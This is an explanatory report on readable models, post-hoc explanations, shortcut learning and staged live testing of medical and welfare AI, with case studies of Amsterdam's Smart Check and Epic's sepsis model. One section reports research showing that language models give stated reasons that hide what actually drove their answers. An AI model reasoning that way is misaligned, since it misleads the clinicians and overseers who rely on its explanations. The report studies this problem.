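g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[Y] is the probability p of a yes, and g converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The model starts from a baseline, β₀, and adds a contribution from each input. Each input has a curve, fⱼ, that gives its contribution and that anyone can plot. The last sum adjusts for pairs of inputs.

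To produce the curves, the software fits very small decision trees to one input at a time. It cycles through the inputs, with each tree correcting errors left by earlier ones, and then adds up all the trees for each input. As *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains, the software can also retrain the model on random subsets of the records, which smooths the curves and gives a confidence interval around each one.

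Suppose the invented hospital's sepsis score worked this way. For one patient, the calculation might be:

| Input | Patient's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −3.0 |
| Temperature | 38.9 °C | +0.9 |
| Pulse | 118 a minute | +0.7 |
| Breathing rate | 26 a minute | +0.8 |
| White cell count | 15 billion per litre | +0.4 |
| Age | 71 | +0.2 |
| Temperature and pulse together | | −0.2 |
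| Total | | −0.2 |

The pair adjustment is negative because fever speeds up the pulse, so a fast pulse is less informative in a patient with a fever. Log-odds of −0.2 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 45%. This is above the 30% threshold, so the system raises an alert. If someone mistyped the breathing rate and the true value contributes nothing, the total is −1.0, the probability is 27%, and there should be no alert. A nurse who sees the table knows which measurement to repeat.

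The curves can also reveal a dangerous mistake before anyone uses the model. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One of their models learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that followed the model might have sent them home. The researchers' neural network was more accurate, but they decided against using it because they could not tell what else it had learned. For *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine on pneumonia records. It learned the same pattern, but doctors could see the asthma term and correct it.

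The task was narrow, and the recorded deaths were presumably correct. The mistake would have improved the system's score in a test on past patients, because those with asthma really had died less often. Recognising the problem required someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and fixing these improved accuracy far more than switching algorithms did. Rudin also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

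COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which some judges may not realise. If the model were readable, judges could see this omission and allow for it.

Rudin later proposed a reason why simple models do so well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) distinguishes noisy problems, in which identical inputs can have different outcomes, from problems with almost no noise. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release, so no model can predict reoffending perfectly. Many different models then perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Recognizing a chair in a photograph involves almost no noise, because identical photographs have the same correct answer. Rudin accepts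 that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language, where noise is often this low.

Experiments on tables of data broadly support the argument. *InterpretML* found explainable boosting machines about as accurate as leading opaque methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories, such as sepsis or no sepsis. The hospital would therefore have to try several methods.

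*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy. A larger additive model is more accurate but harder to read, and *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) notes that one with hundreds or thousands of terms is much less transparent. Cao and colleagues' models of kidney injury had 426 inputs, and few people would study a curve for each one. Using fewer inputs therefore improves readability more than limiting the model to one hospital or task.

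Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) write in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that the best results on tabular data now come from large, opaque pretrained models. They changed the last step of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and performance on 55 datasets stayed about the same. A doctor could look up the cases with the most weight. This explains a single prediction but not the whole model, because the network that determines which cases count as similar is still opaque.

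### Explaining one output of an opaque model

If nobody can read the model, a separate program can estimate how much each input contributed to an output. This is called feature attribution, and SHAP is a popular method. It treats the inputs as if they arrived one by one in a random order and credits each with the average change it causes. With d inputs, the credit for input j is

Φⱼ = Σ [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

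where the sum runs over every set J of the other inputs, and |J| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have this patient's values and the rest vary as they do across all patients. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

Suppose a model uses only pulse and temperature, and its average output is 10%. Fixing the pulse at the patient's value raises the average to 20%, fixing the temperature raises it to 25%, and fixing both gives the patient's score, 45%. The pulse adds 10 points if it is fixed first and 20 if it is fixed second, so its credit is the average, 15. The temperature adds 15 or 25, so its credit is 20. Together they account for the 35 points between the average output and the patient's score.

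Rudin objects that explanations like these cannot fully match the model, because a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary. If a simplified copy gives the same output as the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. Even a copy that always matches the model's output may use different inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so a copy could use race to reproduce a reoffending score that does not use it.

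*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximation can still be useful. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, but people rely on them anyway. The paper also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs.

How much an attribution reveals depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what someone who knows a patient's score and its explanation can infer about the model's other predictions. They prove that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, the SHAP values add no information about those predictions beyond what the score provides. If the tree must be shallow, the values rule out some possibilities. They prove similar results for other common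 methods, including counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse a decision. Explanations are therefore most reliable for fairly simple models, which are already the easiest to understand without them.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the output. In Rudin's example, the map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute. The map shows which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them.

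### Shortcuts in medical images

Developers hope heatmaps will reveal shortcuts, which are cues that predict the outcome in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described a well-known case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A neural network could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly. Ranking the X-rays by source alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

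In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported a similar problem. The X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came largely from different sources, and the models relied partly on cues such as text markers at the edges of the images. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. All these systems had one well-defined task, but the definition specified only which answers were correct, not how the network should reach them.

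Recent work casts doubt on whether heatmaps can reliably expose such shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

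A good explanation would have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for those networks than for the others. Clark and colleagues tried five popular attribution methods, and all of them highlighted it for every network, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether a photograph contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while how the network was trained explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

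Combining saliency maps from many images may work better. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained with watermarks on different shares of the zebra pictures. The combined maps clearly showed the watermark's influence once at least 15% of the zebra training pictures were watermarked. Every network was tested on the same watermarked images, so the watermark's visibility cannot explain the difference between networks. Comparing several models on the same images is therefore more informative than looking at one map.

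*Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, notes that methods for detecting this kind of bias often cover only one type and require testers to know about it beforehand. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), shortcuts linked to patients' demographics can be diffuse, so unlike a watermark, they have no consistent region for a map to highlight.

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the output changes. Testers can cover a text marker or paste one onto a healthy patient's X-ray. Comparing results from several hospitals can also expose a shortcut nobody suspected.

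### Do explanations help people catch errors?

People often follow an AI system's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

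In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased model. They gave 457 US clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

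Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The 95% interval for the heatmaps' benefit with the biased models runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have helped a little, but the clinicians were still clearly less accurate than without AI.

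Two experiments found similar results with explanations in words. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.6% instead of 69.9%) but no more likely to override wrong advice. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without diagnoses from GPT-4.

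| Experiment | Measure when the AI was wrong or biased | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians' accuracy | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Wrong diagnoses rejected | 69.4% | 69.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the gain probably came from better advice. The gain was no longer significant in cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. A different format, in which GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with reasons, did clear harm. When the first diagnosis was wrong,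 radiologists still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases.

Built-in explanations have not clearly done better than heatmaps. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a model that estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with images from its training. Ten clinicians were wrong by 23.5 days on average when working alone, by 15.7 with the model's estimates, and by 14.3 when they also saw its comparisons. The last improvement could easily be due to chance, but the clinicians' confidence still rose slightly. Some did worse with explanations, and neither age nor experience predicted which ones.

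Readable models can even make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people, using models that differed only in the number of inputs and whether users could see the workings. People found it easier to predict what a model would do when it had few inputs and they could see its workings. But people who could see the workings were worse at spotting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. These results are compatible with Rudin's examples, in which experts used readable models to find problems during development. They suggest that hospitals should expect more from a careful review of the curves before launch than from showing them to a busy nurse with every alert.

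Users may also ignore explanations or be too easily impressed by them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of participants shown an explanation containing a hidden attention test missed the test, although the researchers admit they hid it too well. *When more precision is worse* (2026) found that people who judged an AI system by its explanations seemed indifferent to overfitting (where a model learns irrelevant details of its training examples) and even rewarded shortcuts.

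Some results are more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions, partly because the radiologists overruled more of the system's mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that AI fact-checking explanations that quoted the relevant evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice. In both cases, users could check the explanation directly, by looking at the marked spot or reading the quotation. It is much harder for a doctor to work out from a heatmap over an elderly patient's bones that the model is using age as a shortcut.

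Another approach is to tell users that a model is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the public to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with recommendations and the chart.

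Chance could explain the whole pattern. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups tends to be larger by chance when there are fewer decisions. Someone equally accurate for both groups, at about the participants' overall rate of 60%, would show an average gap of roughly 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers would not matter, but the gaps they measured are no larger than these. The idea is worth testing with equal numbers of decisions.

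### A language model's stated reasons

Relins and Birks warn that a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and experiments support this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified it with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Relins and Birks cite later work that also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted cues.

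Users have difficulty telling whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared models' reasoning with explanations generated separately, after the answer. People rated the separate explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although those explanations had played no part in producing it. The more convincing an explanation was, the worse people were at detecting wrong answers. Confining a general-purpose model to one job leaves this problem in place but makes its explanations easier to test. If the job is to assess sepsis risk, testers can change one fact in a patient's notes and see whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

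### Fidelity, stability and error detection

Before launch, a hospital can estimate the fidelity of its explanations, which is how well they match the model. The contributions that an explainable boosting machine reports match it exactly because the model adds them up to calculate its score. For an opaque model, testers can replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with typical values, then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is faithful, the first change should move the score much more than the second. For heatmaps, testers can scramble the network's weights and generate the map again. If it hardly changes, it does not reflect what the network learned.

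An explanation is stable if it stays the same when nothing important has changed. Günther and colleagues note that attribution methods often give different results from one another and are sensitive to their settings. Testers can run the method twice on the same 200 patients, using different reasonable settings each time, and count how often the top three inputs are the same. If they match for 150 patients, stability is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. Testers can also retrain the model on a random subset of the records to check whether the explanations depend on chance features of the data.

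Measuring error detection requires a trial with staff. The hospital could mix wrong scores into a set of past cases, show explanations to half of the nurses, and count how many wrong scores and how many correct scores each half rejects. If it counted only the wrong scores, an explanation that made nurses distrust every score would look helpful. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong scores rejected would take about 385 wrong scores in each half, by the formula used earlier for bias tests. If each nurse reviewed ten wrong scores, the hospital would need 77 nurses in total, and probably more because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. A hospital too small for such a trial should assume that explanations will not help its staff catch more errors.

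## Testing in live conditions before full use

An AI system can do well on past records but badly in use. Archived records are more complete than the data available at the bedside, and nobody was acting on the system's scores when those records were made. An organisation can look for such problems in stages and leave the only test that affects people until last.

### Five tests, from archive to pilot

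The invented hospital could test its sepsis alert in this order.

| Test | Patients | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Past patients from the training period whom the developers left out of training | Whether the model learned chance details of its training cases |
| Later data | Patients who came to the same place after the training period | Loss of accuracy over time |
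| Local validation | Past patients from the place of use | Differences between places in patients, measurements and record-keeping |
| Silent running | Current patients, with scores that the system records but staff do not see | Late or missing inputs, and the number of alerts to expect |
| Limited pilot | Current patients, with scores that some staff see | How staff respond, and whether patients benefit |

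A hospital that trains a model on its own records can combine the second and third tests. All five tests can miss a wrong label, so clinicians still have to check a sample of the recorded outcomes.

In a silent run, the model scores current patients but staff never see the scores, so the scores cannot change anyone's treatment or the outcomes that doctors record. Silent runs find problems that tests on past records miss. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the white cell count at 9:30. If the archive files the result under 8:00, a test on past records gives the model the count an hour and a half before anyone had it. In a silent run, the model has only the results that have arrived. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) also recommends checking how often inputs are missing, how quickly the system responds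 and how often it receives data from patients it cannot handle.

Performance can drop in live testing. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. In a three-month silent run on 884 notes, the system did worse than it had on older notes, which the researchers attribute to changes in documentation and patient mix. Silent runs can have administrative advantages. When an NHS trust ran a chest X-ray system silently, managers could approve the run as a service evaluation, and the results helped staff choose the system's settings (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026).

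No formal guidance exists on how to conduct a silent run, according to a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026). The right length depends on what the run is meant to test. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hospital silently testing a slightly recalibrated sepsis model for seven days. The invented hospital's six wards would see about 96 patients in that time, enough to reveal a broken data feed or excessive alerts. But only about ten of them would have sepsis. If the system flagged nine of those ten, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 60% to 98%. Three months would provide about 125 sepsis cases, and the interval for a measured sensitivity of 86% would be about 80% to 92%.

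The hospital needs a pilot with a comparison group to find out what staff do with the scores. It could choose three wards at random to receive alerts and leave the other three as they are. Suppose the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour rises from 50% to 60% on the wards with alerts. If it also rises from 50% to 57% on the other wards, perhaps because of a new training course, the alerts account for about 3 points of the improvement, not 10. With so few wards, chance differences between them could still distort the result, so the hospital might switch which wards receive alerts halfway through.

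Fosset and colleagues recommend that a hospital decide before a pilot begins when it would suspend the system or return to an earlier version. For example, the hospital could stop the pilot if fewer than 40 of the first 200 alerts are correct. If the true share of correct alerts is 29%, as in the earlier example, this rule has about a 0.2% chance of stopping the pilot by mistake. If the true share is 15%, the rule stops the pilot about 97% of the time. Because three wards would take about 14 weeks to produce 200 alerts, the hospital also needs a rule for suspending the system immediately after a serious incident.

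### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and less bias.

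The system was narrow in almost every sense. It had one task in one city and used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its model was an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable type. The city excluded sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any applicant who scored above 0.56.

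The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run further tests on its data. The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
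| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. (The city called this the "false positive share", but it differs from the earlier measure of that name.)

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

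The city then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose the training data contain 500 Western applicants, 200 of whom warranted investigation, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of whom did. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, there would be 250 such cases in each group. The formula gives each Western case a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each non-Western case a weight of 250/300, or about 0.83. For applicants who did not warrant investigation, the weights are reversed, with about 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. The model then learns from weighted data in which half of each group warranted investigation. Amsterdam's weights shifted in the same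 directions.

After the change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The city had not looked for a gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, and that gap had grown too.

The city ran a live pilot in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

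Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November. Their disagreement suggests that the city had not decided in advance what result would end the pilot. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the pilot failed, and what remains unexplained

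The extra investigations have a likely cause. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 7% of ordinary applicants warranted investigation, that exactly half of the training cases did, and that each kind of applicant looked the same in both populations. The model's odds would then need to shrink in line with the base rate:

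(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096

These odds correspond to a probability of about 9%, so the model would have flagged people with a 9% chance of warranting investigation as if the chance were 56%. The right threshold would have been about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold was probably too low and considers this easy to fix. Fixing it may have been harder, because the training data included only people who had already seemed suspicious enough to investigate, and ordinary applicants may be quite different. It is also unclear why the city had not raised the threshold after the run on the 2021–22 applications.

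The choice of training cases could explain the first model's bias too. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds than non-Dutch applicants, a smaller share of the investigated Dutch applicants would have had real problems. A model trained on those investigations would learn to associate characteristics common among Dutch applicants with low risk. The rates in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. This gap fits that explanation, but it would also fit a real difference between the groups. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the percentages themselves are uncertain.

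Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal. It removes the link between group and outcome in the training data, so it will overcorrect if that link is weaker among ordinary applicants. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, a minority group had a higher base rate than the majority, and reweighting raised the share of the minority group's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this increase in missed cases, and overall accuracy barely changed. With one type of model, reweighting turned a gap of 0.3 percentage points into a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. But the simulated models used group membership as an input. Smart Check did not use nationality, so reweighting could work only through inputs that correlate with it, which makes the effects harder to predict. Reweighting alone also cannot explain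 why the model looked fair on the applications from 2021–22 but not on those from 2023.

Part of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. The rate for women, 22% higher, would be 12.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points, making chance a less likely explanation.

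A comparison group would have helped to separate these causes, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. According to the city's register entry, staff checked applications after the model had flagged them and could refer others for investigation. Such checks do not show whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether they also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals that summer. Since caseworkers had shown the same pattern before, the reversal might have come partly from how investigators judged applications.

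The city later could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ slightly from those in its own bias report, so the cause of the reversal may never be known. But the city could have discovered much of the problem without investigating anyone, by running the reweighted model silently on new applications in 2023 while caseworkers still made the decisions, and having investigators review a sample without consequences for the applicants. Making the model readable could not replace this test, because a plot of each input's effect does not show who will apply in the future or whether the labels are right.

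### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, developed and tested the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

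In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference to how Epic had labelled sepsis, so this was not a case of drift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not clinically useful, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

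Later results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Individual results range from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The lowest, which is worse than chance, comes from a test that counted only predictions made before doctors began treatment.

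One hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced alerts from Epic's model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that the alerts may simply have led doctors to record more mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die each year. If alerts add 50 patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the alerts saved no one. The hospital only compared results before and after the change, but wards without alerts would have been a better comparison.

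### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, a large collection of decision trees that each health system trains further on its own records. In a 2025 study of one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They compared the sites at the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

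| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so the ranking of patients held up well in live use. The original version ran silently on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but all four sites had trained it on local records, so the improvement may have come from the better model, the local training, or both.

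A threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. That limit on the model's scope is sensible, but it removed almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases, and staff had to recognise those patients without the model's help.

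Live use makes accuracy harder to measure. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and there were signs of organ failure. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient may be counted as having sepsis partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

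A silent run avoids the problem. Dutta and colleagues trained the new version on records from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it for almost six months in 2024 without showing anyone the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89, slightly above Epic's own range of 0.84 to 0.88, and weekly checks found no drift.

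That average depends heavily on which patients it includes. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. If a hospital narrowed the system's scope to those patients, the measured AUROC would be much lower even though the model had not changed, because the patients who are easiest to rank would be excluded. A hospital that plans to use the alert only on its wards therefore needs results for ward patients.

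The model ranked patients well but still raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues had these results before any nurse received an alert, so they could choose a higher threshold, limit the alert to certain departments, or decide against using it.

### Eye screening in ordinary clinics

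Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, is a clearer success. An AI system is used to determine from a photograph of the eye whether the patient needs a specialist. The table combines figures from *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* and *From validation to public health impact* (2026).

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
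| Google's system on two sets of stored photographs, 2016 | Over 96% | Over 93% |
| IDx-DR in a trial at ten primary-care sites | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Various systems in 34 real-world studies, combined | 94% | 89% |

Each row describes a different system, so the table does not follow one product over time. But accuracy in ordinary clinics was close to what developers had achieved on stored photographs, whereas the first sepsis model's performance fell from around 0.8 to 0.63.

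According to *From validation to public health impact*, eye screening is a suitable task because it has structured images, standard disease thresholds and clear referral decisions. The source of the labels probably matters too. Specialists can regrade the same photograph without knowing what the AI system decided, whereas the labels for Smart Check and the first sepsis model depended on what caseworkers or doctors had chosen to do. All three systems had a single task, but only in eye screening could testers check the answer independently of the decisions the system was meant to improve.

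The combined figures for real-world use cover only photographs that were clear enough to grade. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need a specialist. If every photograph is usable, the system refers 193 people, 94 who need a specialist and 99 who don't. If a tenth of the photographs are unusable and the clinic refers those patients as a precaution, the total rises to about 274. Fosset and colleagues describe a system in Thailand that had matched specialists on stored images, but in clinics it rejected photographs or timed out because of poor lighting and slow internet. With a silent run in those clinics, staff could have counted the rejected photographs before any patient's care depended on the system.

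## Estimating how fast performance will decay

A pilot shows how accurate a system is at launch. The hypothetical hospital permits its sepsis alert for twelve months, so it also needs to estimate how much accuracy the alert could lose in that time. It can do this by using old records to simulate launching the alert several years ago.

### Testing a model on the years that followed

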